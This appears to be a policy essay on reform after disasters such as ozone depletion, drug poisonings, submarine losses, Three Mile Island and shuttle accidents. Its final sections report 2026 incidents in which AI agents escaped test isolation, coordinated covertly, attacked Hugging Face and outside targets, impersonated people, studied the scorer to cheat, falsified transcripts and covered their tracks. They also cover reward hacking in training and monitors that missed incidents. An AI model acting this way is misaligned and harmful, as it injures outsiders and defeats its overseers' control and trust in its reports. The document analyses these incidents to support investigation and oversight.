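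Air measurements could show which region the emissions came from, but not who was responsible. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaign group, found the culprits by contacting Chinese makers of insulating foam, many of whom said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternative. Chinese authorities inspected foam makers and shut down illegal production. By 2019 global CFC-11 emissions had fallen back to about their level before the rise.

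The trade ban could do little about this kind of breach. It gave China's government a strong reason to remain a member in good standing, and perhaps to act quickly once foreign scientists had published the evidence, but it gave a foam maker in Shandong no similar reason to comply. The monitoring worked because CFC-11 has no natural source, lasts for decades and mixes through the whole atmosphere, so illegal producers could not hide it for long. Even so, the emissions went on for about five years before anyone outside the industry reported them.

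### HFCs and the Kigali Amendment

The HFCs that replaced CFCs spared the ozone layer but still warmed the climate. HFC-134a replaced CFC-12 in refrigerators and car air conditioners. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-134a traps more than 1,000 times as much heat as a tonne of carbon dioxide. A tonne of CFC-12 traps about 10,000 times as much, so the switch helped the climate too. But HFC emissions rose quickly as more people bought air conditioners, and the limits on ozone-depleting chemicals did not cover them.

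Micronesia and Mauritius proposed adding HFCs to the treaty in 2009. Some governments objected that a treaty on ozone should not regulate chemicals that do not deplete it, and the parties did not agree until 2016, in Kigali, Rwanda. Under the Kigali Amendment, most developed countries must cut HFCs by 85% by 2036. Most developing countries have until 2045 to cut them by 80%, and a smaller group that includes India and several Gulf states has until 2047 to reach 85%. The Fund helps pay for the cuts, and members are due to stop trading HFCs with non-parties in 2033. Chemical companies again had replacements to sell, and the largest American producers supported the amendment.

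IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026) estimates that phasing down HFCs will avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, but only about 0.1°C of that by 2050. IGSD campaigned for the Kigali Amendment, which requires the phase-down, and the higher figure assumes that HFC use would otherwise have grown rapidly. The cuts have also been slow. The warming effect of HFCs in the atmosphere grew by about a third between 2016 and 2020, and most developing countries did not have to freeze their use until 2024.

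## Which features explain targeted reform

Seals on medicine bottles, crash investigations and the ozone treaty addressed root causes in quite different ways. If shared features explain their success, other successful reforms should have those features too, and at least some failed reforms should lack them.

### Eight candidate features

The four tests for a response suggest that a problem needs four features before any response can pass them. Investigators must be able to trace the mechanism, or a reform will match the cause only by luck. Reformers need a control point, a place in the causal chain where a few actors can stop many harms, since a rule that millions of people must each obey is hard to enforce. An affordable substitute for the dangerous product or practice keeps the burden low. Measurable results let people check whether the reform works and whether it still works ten years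 later.

Institutions also help explain targeted reform. An expert body that already exists can act while the public is still paying attention. If it is independent of whoever gets the blame, it has less reason to stop its inquiry early. Producers who gain from a common rule will support it, or at least fight it less. A power to revise the rule makes it possible to correct a weak first attempt, such as the first rules on capsules and CFCs.

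| Feature | Tylenol tampering | Air accidents | Ozone depletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable mechanism | Yes, though nobody identified the poisoner | Usually | Yes, but proof for the Antarctic hole came after the treaty |
| Control point | Yes: drug packaging lines | Partly: regulators control aircraft, licences and routes | Yes: about 15 producers |
| Affordable substitute | Yes: a few cents a package | Varies: training is cheap, new equipment often is not | Partly: cheap for sprays, uncertain for many other uses in 1987 |
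| Measurable results | No | Yes overall, seldom for a single measure | Yes |
| Expert body in place | Yes: the FDA | Yes: the NTSB | Partly: the treaty's own panels came later |
| Independence from the blamed party | Partly: the FDA had overlooked the danger, and industry drafted much of the rule | Yes | Partly: industry engineers sat on the technical committees |
| Producers who gain from a common rule | Yes | Partly: airlines need public confidence but resist some costs | Yes, some sooner than others |
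| Power to revise the rule | Yes, though the FDA used it slowly | The FAA has it, the NTSB does not | Yes |

Several of these entries are debatable, and all were made with hindsight. In 1987 a sceptic could reasonably have entered "no" for CFC substitutes in electronics. The only clear "no" is for measurable results in the Tylenol case, because nobody can measure what the seals achieved. Either targeted reform does not require measurable results, or the seals were less successful than people think.

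### What scholars of policy after disasters found

John Kingdon's model of agenda windows explains why policymakers consider a proposal. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, traces the model to an older "garbage can" theory of organisations, in which problems and solutions arise independently. Policy entrepreneurs, people who invest time, energy and money in a proposal, then present it as the answer to a problem that has attracted attention. Nothing in this process favours proposals that address root causes.

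The model is popular but hard to test. DeLeo and colleagues found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited it but only 334 that applied it. An earlier review reported that scholars using the model disagreed about what its terms meant.

According to a review, Thomas Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* (2007), which asks whether policymakers learn from disasters, separates policy learning from mere policy change. The aftermath of 11 September 2001 brought much change but little learning, at least in emergency management. Birkland's *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* argues that emergency crews in New York and at the Pentagon performed reasonably well. The more plausible failures were in intelligence, immigration controls and military planning. Yet Congress moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which helps states cope with floods and hurricanes,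 into a new Department of Homeland Security, and left out the FBI and the CIA, which could do far more than FEMA to prevent an attack.

Birkland attributes this partly to FEMA's political weakness, since it had fewer supporters to oppose the move. Attention to natural hazards then declined, although Birkland concedes that Hurricane Katrina might have overwhelmed even a stronger FEMA. A government can therefore understand fairly well what went wrong and still reorganise whichever agency is easiest to move.

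In their study of the US drug law of 1938, *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin describe a familiar story in which a dramatic event exposes the dangers of an unregulated market and public anger pushes politicians to act. The main rival explanation, capture theory, holds that regulated industries shape the rules for their own benefit. Balleisen and colleagues quote Carpenter and Sin's warning that the fact that a rule followed a crisis does not show what produced it. The Tylenol rule, for example, is consistent with both explanations, because it followed a national scare and also gave manufacturers the uniform federal standard they wanted.

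The historian Edward Balleisen and colleagues compared responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in *Policy Shock*. The responses ranged from cosmetic measures that disguised inaction to reorganised agencies and tighter standards. Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, lists what separates significant reform from the cosmetic kind:

- a government already committed to reforms that opponents had blocked
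- severe harm, with recognisable villains and victims
- a sense among the public that the same thing could happen to them
- a persuasive story about what the crisis meant
- several crises of the same type

Most of the features on this list explain how much changes after a crisis, but even a very large change can miss the cause. The exception is repeated crises, which Balleisen thinks add pressure and also help people refine their ideas. The later capsule poisonings did both. According to the slides, reform often takes a decade or more. One option they include is a permanent, independent agency, modeled on the NTSB or the Dutch Safety Board, that would investigate crises and monitor what happened to its recommendations.

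### Why three successes prove so little

Suppose that 100 crises led to ten targeted reforms, and that an expert body was already in place in all ten cases. If one was also in place in 80 of the 90 crises that did not lead to targeted reform, then crises with an expert body led to targeted reform 10 times in 90, or 11%, barely above the overall rate of 10%. If one was in place in only nine of those 90, the figure is 10 in 19, or 53%. Someone who studies only the ten successes cannot tell which situation holds, and so cannot tell whether the expert body made a large difference or almost none.

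The same problem limits the table above and some of the scholarship. Balleisen and colleagues acknowledge that they chose cases in which regulation had usually changed, because they wanted to know how it changes rather than whether it does.

Even a few more cases can help, because a success that lacked a feature shows that reform doesn't require it, and a failure that had the feature shows that it doesn't guarantee reform. But there are eight features and only about as many cases, which is too few to measure how much each feature matters. The cases below are also well known, so they may not be representative.

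### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the stalled drug bill

In September 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, began shipping a raspberry-flavoured liquid version of sulfanilamide. Doctors had safely used the drug as tablets and powder against streptococcal infections. The company's chemist had dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a poisonous antifreeze. No law required toxicity tests, and the company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity.

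*Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that more than 100 people died in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats. The American Medical Association's laboratory identified the poison, and almost all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists went out to find the remaining bottles. They and local officials helped to recover 234 of the 240 gallons. But the FDA could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. The agency would have had no charge to bring if the label had said "solution".

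Congress had held hearings on a new drug law in 1933, but the bill had stalled. After the deaths, legislators added a section requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, and passed the bill in 1938. A ban on diethylene glycol in medicines would have been quicker to write but would not have covered other untested solvents.

Ballentine credits the new section with protecting the United States from thalidomide, a sedative that caused thousands of birth defects in other countries. The Cato Institute objects that the FDA learned about those birth defects only when the public did, and that the company withdrew its application voluntarily. Both points can be true, because an FDA reviewer had been holding up the application over other doubts about the drug, which was therefore not on general sale when the news arrived.

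The case had a traceable mechanism, an expert agency and an obvious control point, which was the manufacturer before the first sale. Safe tablets were already available. But any interest drug makers had in a common rule had not been enough to pass the bill in four years. The FDA was also not a neutral judge of the disaster, since its commissioner was campaigning for the law and used the deaths to argue for it. The central rule was in a statute that only Congress could change, and Congress next strengthened it in 1962, after thalidomide.

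### USS Thresher and a cause nobody has settled

The nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963 with 129 people aboard. The Navy has never established exactly why. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gives the Navy's best reconstruction, in which a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room, salt spray short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice then blocked the air system that should have emptied the ballast tanks. During Thresher's last overhaul, inspectors had tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 silver-brazed joints and found 14% of them substandard. At that rate, more than 400 of the submarine's joints may have been substandard.

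A U.S. Naval Institute article for the sixtieth anniversary, based on declassified records, casts doubt on a major flood. The crew of the escort ship on the surface heard the hull collapse but not flooding. The article suggests that smaller leaks made the submarine too heavy. It puts most of the blame on the decision to nearly double the depth limit, from 700 feet to 1,300, while using systems and procedures from boats built for shallower depths.

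Within two months of the loss, and without waiting to settle the question, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a certification programme that covers only the parts that keep a submarine watertight and bring it back to the surface. Shipyards must keep records of the materials, welds and tests in those parts, and the Navy will not certify a boat without them, however good the work was. The Navy also installed an emergency system that sends air to the ballast tanks by a shorter and less obstructed route. These measures make sense on either account of the sinking, because both involve doubtful joints and a ballast system that failed. A response can address root causes without knowing the exact sequence of events if it covers the conditions that the rival explanations share.

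Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. It has since lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. Sullivan told Congress that SUBSAFE would not have addressed the causes of that loss, but the Naval Sea Systems Command describes the causes as unknown. The drop in losses is too large to dismiss as evidence that SUBSAFE worked, though better designs and the retirement of older boats presumably helped too.

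SUBSAFE succeeded without the kind of independence the NTSB has, since the Navy owned the submarines, set the standards and ran the inquiry. But the Navy made separate offices responsible for delivering submarines, setting technical requirements and auditing the work. It also revised the programme's criteria 37 times in the first 11 years. In the mid-1980s, audits and a senior review found that people had begun to treat the standards as goals, with a complacency "fostered by past success". The Navy tightened the programme before it had lost another boat.

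### Three Mile Island and an industry that inspects itself

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open in Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators' response made the problem worse, and part of the reactor core melted. Nobody was injured. President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny to investigate. The commission found that the same kind of valve failure had occurred eleven times before, but the industry had not shared what it knew (Blandford and May 2012, *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*). Operators had also sometimes assumed that a plant was safe as long as it met the long list of formal requirements.

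Utility executives later told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, that by April and May 1979 they had seen they needed a way to help one another with safety. They formally established the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December, according to INPO's *Our history*. INPO evaluates plants, rates them and passes on what it learns. The ratings are private, but insurers use them to set premiums. Membership is voluntary, and every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the NRC's chair as calling INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

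Competing nuclear operators submit to INPO's oversight because one bad accident could ruin all of them. Rees's study of the industry's self-regulation is titled *Hostages of Each Other* for this reason. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that unplanned reactor shutdowns fell nearly tenfold from about 530 in 1985, and that workers' radiation exposure fell to about a sixth of its 1985 level. The NRC was improving its own oversight in the same years, so not all of this improvement is due to INPO.

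INPO was set up after the crisis and is not independent of the industry, so targeted reform evidently does not require a body that is independent or already in place. But INPO depends heavily on operators' shared interest, which has limits. INPO estimates that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so preventing one pays for itself. Blandford and May found that nuclear operators more often adopted lessons that made plants run more efficiently than lessons, such as improving flood defences, that required immediate spending to guard against an uncertain disaster. A 1999 flood at the Le Blayais plant in France showed the danger of flooding twelve years before a tsunami disabled the backup power at Fukushima.

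The arrangement has also been difficult to extend. Plant operators founded an international counterpart after Chernobyl, but it has little authority and mostly shares information. Camacho reports that by April 2026 only one of nine companies in a US federal pilot scheme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Companies that have never run a reactor have not yet seen how INPO would benefit them.

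### Why NASA lost a second shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after a seal failed in one of its booster rockets. A presidential commission found the faulty joint and also criticised how NASA had decided to launch despite engineers' warnings about the cold. NASA redesigned the joint, and it never caused another loss. In February 2003 Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven people, after a piece of foam had struck its left wing during launch.

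The Challenger and Columbia accidents had different technical causes, a failed booster seal and a foam strike, but their organisational causes were much the same. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, as quoted by the Center for Public Integrity, concluded that practices from the time of Challenger "had returned", including schedule pressure and "a silent safety program". In both cases, damage on earlier flights had been a warning. Seals had eroded and foam had fallen off, but the crews had come home safely and managers had gradually come to regard the damage as normal.

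After Challenger, NASA had a traceable failure mechanism, an independent inquiry and complete control over its own shuttles. That was enough to fix the joint, which engineers could redesign, test and inspect, but not the organisation. Although NASA set up a new safety office, safety staff still depended on funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. The commission had disbanded, so it could not object, and the pressure to fly on time and within budget continued. After the Columbia accident, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* predicted that its own recommendations for organisational change would be "internally resisted".

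The board compared NASA with three organisations that successfully manage high risk, including the Navy's submarine programme. The Navy had also grown complacent in the 1980s, but it had auditors whose job was to notice complacency and an office that could act on their findings.

### Climate change

Climate change has many of the features in the table. Scientists understand greenhouse warming much better than they understood the ozone hole in 1987, and they can measure both emissions and temperatures. An international panel of experts has advised governments since 1988. Governments meet every year and are supposed to submit new pledges under the Paris Agreement every five years, so they have many chances to revise their commitments. Emissions are probably lower than they would have been without these efforts, but nothing comparable to the CFC phase-out has happened.

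Fossil fuel producers have more to lose than CFC producers did. CFCs were a sideline for DuPont, but a coal or oil company that gave up fossil fuels would have little left to sell. Replacing fossil fuels also means changing more activities, because they still supply most of the world's energy and people use them to make steel, cement and fertiliser as well as electricity. Solar and wind power have become cheap, which solves much of the problem for power stations but much less of it for blast furnaces and aircraft.

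The breadth of the problem also weakens enforcement. The ozone treaty's trade ban covered a fairly short list of chemicals and products. Nearly all traded goods are made using fossil fuels at some stage, so an equivalent ban would cover most world trade. A country that leaves the Paris Agreement loses very little by comparison, and the United States has left twice.

### The features that survive

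The presence of a control point fits these cases best. Every success had one: a packaging line, a CFC plant, a reactor operator, a drug company before its first sale, or the certification of a submarine. Climate change has no control point that narrow. But NASA had complete control over its shuttles and still lost two, so the people at the control point also need a reason to use it. Nuclear utilities and some CFC producers had a commercial reason, drug companies after 1938 had a legal one, and shipyards had a contract with the Navy.

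This suggests that reform depends on producers' shared interest in a common rule only where nobody can compel them to follow it. INPO could hardly exist without that interest, but the Navy could order changes.

Affordability also holds up as an explanation, but it covers more than the availability of a substitute, since SUBSAFE and INPO did not replace any product. It seems to matter whether the people who must pay for a reform can bear the cost and still carry on with most of what they were doing. Climate change differs most from ozone depletion in this respect.

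Targeted reform requires a traceable mechanism, but in a weaker sense than the table implies. Investigators have to know which standing conditions made the harm possible, but they can leave the exact trigger unsettled, as the Navy did. Having an expert body already in place mainly makes the response faster. The FDA and the Navy responded within about two months, while the utilities took about nine months to build INPO from nothing.

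Of these features, independence has the weakest support as a general requirement. SUBSAFE and INPO succeeded without it, and the Challenger commission was independent, but its organisational reforms did not last. The case for independence is still strong where investigators would otherwise have to judge their own agency, as with the Washington helicopter route. We also cannot tell from these few cases how many embarrassing causes the Navy or the nuclear industry might have missed by investigating themselves.

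Measurable results and the power to revise a rule had little to do with whether a first reform passed, but they seem to matter a great deal for whether it lasts, mostly in combination. The Navy's auditors found that standards were slipping, and the Navy could tighten them. The ozone treaty's panels found that a 50% cut was too small, and governments could deepen it. NASA's safety staff had no comparable power over the shuttle programme. A better entry for the table would be a body that keeps checking after public attention has moved on and can get its findings acted on. Crises do not readily produce such a body because it needs funding for decades, while politicians can take credit for a new law within months.

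## The AI agent escapes of 2026 and what investigators could establish

Outside investigators were at OpenAI's offices eight days after the company disclosed that agents had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. They worked out in some detail what the agents had done. They had much less access to evidence about why the agents had done it, and a targeted reform depends on knowing why.

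### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a given software flaw into a working attack on a practice target. The agent proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the agents' full ability, and launched tens of thousands of them. It meant to isolate each agent from the others and from the internet.

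About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), produced with the AI safety group Redwood Research. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI reports that between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

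METR found that within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, so they did not need Hugging Face to get the right answers. But they wrote in their reasoning that they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained the wrong way, so they looked for information about the scorer. OpenAI was not running any such check, and agents could have earned full marks by submitting the flags.

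Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July, after an alert about a later intrusion into its own systems, OpenAI found out that its agents were probably responsible. It told the public on 21 July.

The agents ran on OpenAI's computers and never became a self-sustaining population. Early on 12 July a large share of them, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment for reasons METR could not determine, and the attack began to wind down. But on 19 July agents running on a different model used material that earlier agents left behind to regain administrator access to part of OpenAI's systems.

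### Other incidents in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a similar problem on 28 July. In 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The worst of these actions came from an agent that tried to slip harmful code into a piece of open-source software and posed as several people to press its maintainer into accepting the change. The maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* stresses that the agents had not escaped from a sandbox, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access.

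Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. When Anthropic announced three of the incidents on 30 July, it said that the two affected organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything. It found the fourth in August, among transcripts that its first search had missed. In September, it reported that it had then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems in testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

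None of these incidents was an outbreak either. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the models involved at both companies seem to have stayed focused on the tests they were given.

Milder misbehaviour was already common. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* studied agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It documented 44 incidents in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, for example by breaking out of sandboxes, inventing results or covering their tracks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The count includes only incidents that the companies and METR noticed, so it is a poor measure of how often such incidents happen.

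### Six days at OpenAI

METR sent two of its staff and a Redwood researcher to OpenAI on 29 July for a planned two-day visit. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice in August, bringing the total to six days. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the third they had about 1,300, which METR estimates contain a little over 90% of what agents did on the main message board that week. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits for the analysis.

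The two sides agreed the terms in advance. OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators were to answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What reasoning did they give?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the benchmark itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

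Only the last question directly concerns a cause outside the agents' own reasoning, and OpenAI asked for it to be included. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned fixes were any good.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text. METR points out some redactions, including some context on how OpenAI had trained and used the main model, and states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions. OpenAI also limited the published version to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred.

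The NTSB can subpoena evidence and decide what to investigate, but METR could do only what OpenAI allowed. METR's researchers knew that a harsh inquiry might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators, and they acknowledge that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

The evidence was also hard to use. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), too much for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Sol made mistakes that they took some time to catch, and it often adopted the reviewed agent's point of view uncritically. They could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, also contained entries that agents had falsified.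 All the falsified entries METR found were small and obvious experiments, but it would have had more trouble spotting skilful falsifications.

Thousands of messages, Hugging Face's own records and OpenAI's account all support the basic story of the attack, so these weaknesses affect it less. The investigators' impressions of how well the agents cooperated, or how deceptive they were, depend much more on what GPT-5.6 Sol selected for them to see.

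### What OpenAI's own account adds

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR's. The period it covers starts months earlier than METR's and ends on 20 July, so it includes much of what METR's terms excluded: the first improvised messages in May, the alerts that staff received before the attack, the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and a review of the models' training. METR did not see this report before publication and did not check it. The security company CrowdStrike validated key findings, but OpenAI had engaged it as an adviser.

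OpenAI itself published the facts that reflect worst on it, and it deserves some credit for that. But because the company is the source, outsiders do not know what else the same records contain.

The two accounts differ on what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI describes an attempt to cheat by finding solutions. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, which fits better with their already being able to produce the flags. The difference matters because hiding the solutions more carefully would not have removed a reason to study the scorer.

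*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that OpenAI also left out the exact prompt it gave the agents. METR reports that the instructions clearly limited each agent to one specified flaw and warned that other methods would fail. The agents discussed this limit at length and worked extremely hard to get round it, so a lack of instructions about how to solve the tasks does not explain the cheating.

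### The access a root-cause inquiry needs

On 28 July, METR published its view of what a full investigation would require. It reached its agreement with OpenAI the next day, but got much less than it had described.

| What METR says investigators need | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model, which powered about 95% of the agents |
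| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |
| For the deepest inquiries, retraining without parts of the data | Outside the agreed scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days |

OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not use the main model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. That was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it also made the most important piece of evidence unavailable to investigators.

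Anthropic has promised METR more access. Their agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, lets employees share confidential information, and runs for eight weeks with an option to extend. METR does not appear to have published anything from this inquiry by early December. It has published two other studies of Anthropic, on very different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had much greater access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even when investigators have good access, other people may not be able to check their reasoning.

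AISI also intends to have METR review its incident, but had not settled the scope when it announced this.

### Weak isolation

The simplest explanation for the Hugging Face attack is that the test environment let the agents reach the internet. Without that access, they could not have attacked anyone online. Anthropic likewise believes its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. Weak isolation therefore easily passes the first test for a root cause.

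It is less effective at preventing variants. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI closed the route agents had used to take control of an internal server, but by 8 July the agents had found another way to the internet. At AISI the internet connection was open on purpose, and the agents harmed outsiders without trying to break out. Many useful agents need internet access to do their jobs, so isolation can protect a test laboratory but not most places where people will use agents.

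To find out how much isolation would help, investigators would have to put the same model into a rebuilt environment and see whether it escaped again. METR could not do this because it could not run the main model and the safeguards were out of scope. OpenAI plans to have its own models regularly attack its new defences, which should give at least OpenAI some of the missing evidence.

### Impossible tasks

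ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and the benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% cannot be solved in the intended way. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The trouble in May began similarly, when agents in training needed files they had no permitted way to open.

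The pattern does not separate the effect of impossible tasks from that of hard or long ones. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to join the message board, and an agent that cannot finish its task has more time to explore. A fair experiment would give the same model solvable and unsolvable versions of a task, with equal time for each. METR addressed this question because it was the one OpenAI had added, and concluded that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. But METR could not run the experiment on the main model, so it had to rely on reading transcripts.

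Other incidents suggest that impossible tasks are only part of the explanation. AISI misconfigured some of its runs, which made the task look unsolvable, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. Anthropic built an exercise with no permitted solution and gave it to several models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Since the task was the same, the difference must come from the models.

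Removing broken tasks from benchmarks would be easy and worth doing. It would not help much outside benchmarks, because people will always give agents some jobs that turn out to be impossible.

### Missed alerts

OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate, but it did detect some of the agents' activity. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and gaining unauthorized internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in an ExploitGym test. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* also highlights this decision. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal server, responders discovered that the agents had taken control of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing two days later. The people in charge of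 incident response had not understood the significance of the message board.

This resembles the near misses at Reagan National, where the FAA had the reports but did not act on them. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The alert would have helped only if the team had stopped the test, which staff had declined to do in June. A more promising change is OpenAI's new rule that staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

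To judge how much the missed alerts mattered, investigators would need internal messages and interviews about why the tests continued, and someone other than OpenAI would need to test the new monitors on the old transcripts. METR could not pursue either because its terms excluded the safeguards.

Anthropic has run a trial of this kind on its own incidents. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but another new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led the monitor to accept that claim.

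### Training that rewards cheating

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and an automated grader rewards the attempts that score well. If cheating raises the score and the grader does not detect it, training makes cheating more likely. OpenAI found that this had happened. One model had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it obtained the original, copied it and earned the reward. Similar cheating increased over the training runs behind the attack, and so did the more serious forms of unauthorised communication between agents. OpenAI had also trained the main model for persistence and for working with other agents, according to a passage of the report that CyberScoop quotes.

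I think this account is probably the deepest of the four, because it could explain why models kept pursuing a score at other people's expense in environments with different flaws. It is also the least tested. Models become more capable during training, so they might discover more ways to cheat even if the rewards for cheating had little effect. Anthropic looked for a root cause in its own training and did not find a single one. It focused on what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue the task. This appeared in training but did not become more common as training went on. The two companies measured different behaviours, so their findings do not contradict each other.

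In July, Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that the internet they could see was simulated. It later reran Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript, adding clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks it was wrong to rely so heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. If it had been unable to rerun the model, Anthropic might have looked no further than the configuration error.

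The best evidence on training would come from an ablation, in which one copy of a model is trained with the rewarded cheating left in, another is trained with it removed, and both are given the same test. Only the developer can do this at full scale, and it could be very expensive. The result might also be hard to interpret, because a model may behave better when it detects a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI already disagree about whether newer Claude models improved because of training or because they detect tests.

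One OpenAI result complicates the case for retraining. In preliminary experiments, attacks on infrastructure outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100 when the company added the instructions and surrounding software its customers normally get. Fairly easy measures may therefore suppress much of the behaviour without changing what the model learned. But developers remove some of those protections to measure a model's full abilities, and in those tests they depend much more on its training. No outside investigator has yet published an examination of the training records from either company.

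## Reporting laws and investigation boards proposed for AI

OpenAI chose whether to tell the public about the Hugging Face attack and later what METR could examine, while an airline can make neither choice after a crash. In July 2026 California was the only US state with a law in force that required AI developers to report safety incidents, and its officials concluded that the attack did not qualify.

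### The "critical safety incident"

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that all three laws define "critical safety incident" identically. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because developers will deploy their models in these states as well as elsewhere.

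The definition depends on another term, "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. An incident is reportable if it fits any of four categories:

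| Category | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and this causes death or injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No |
| The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | No |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

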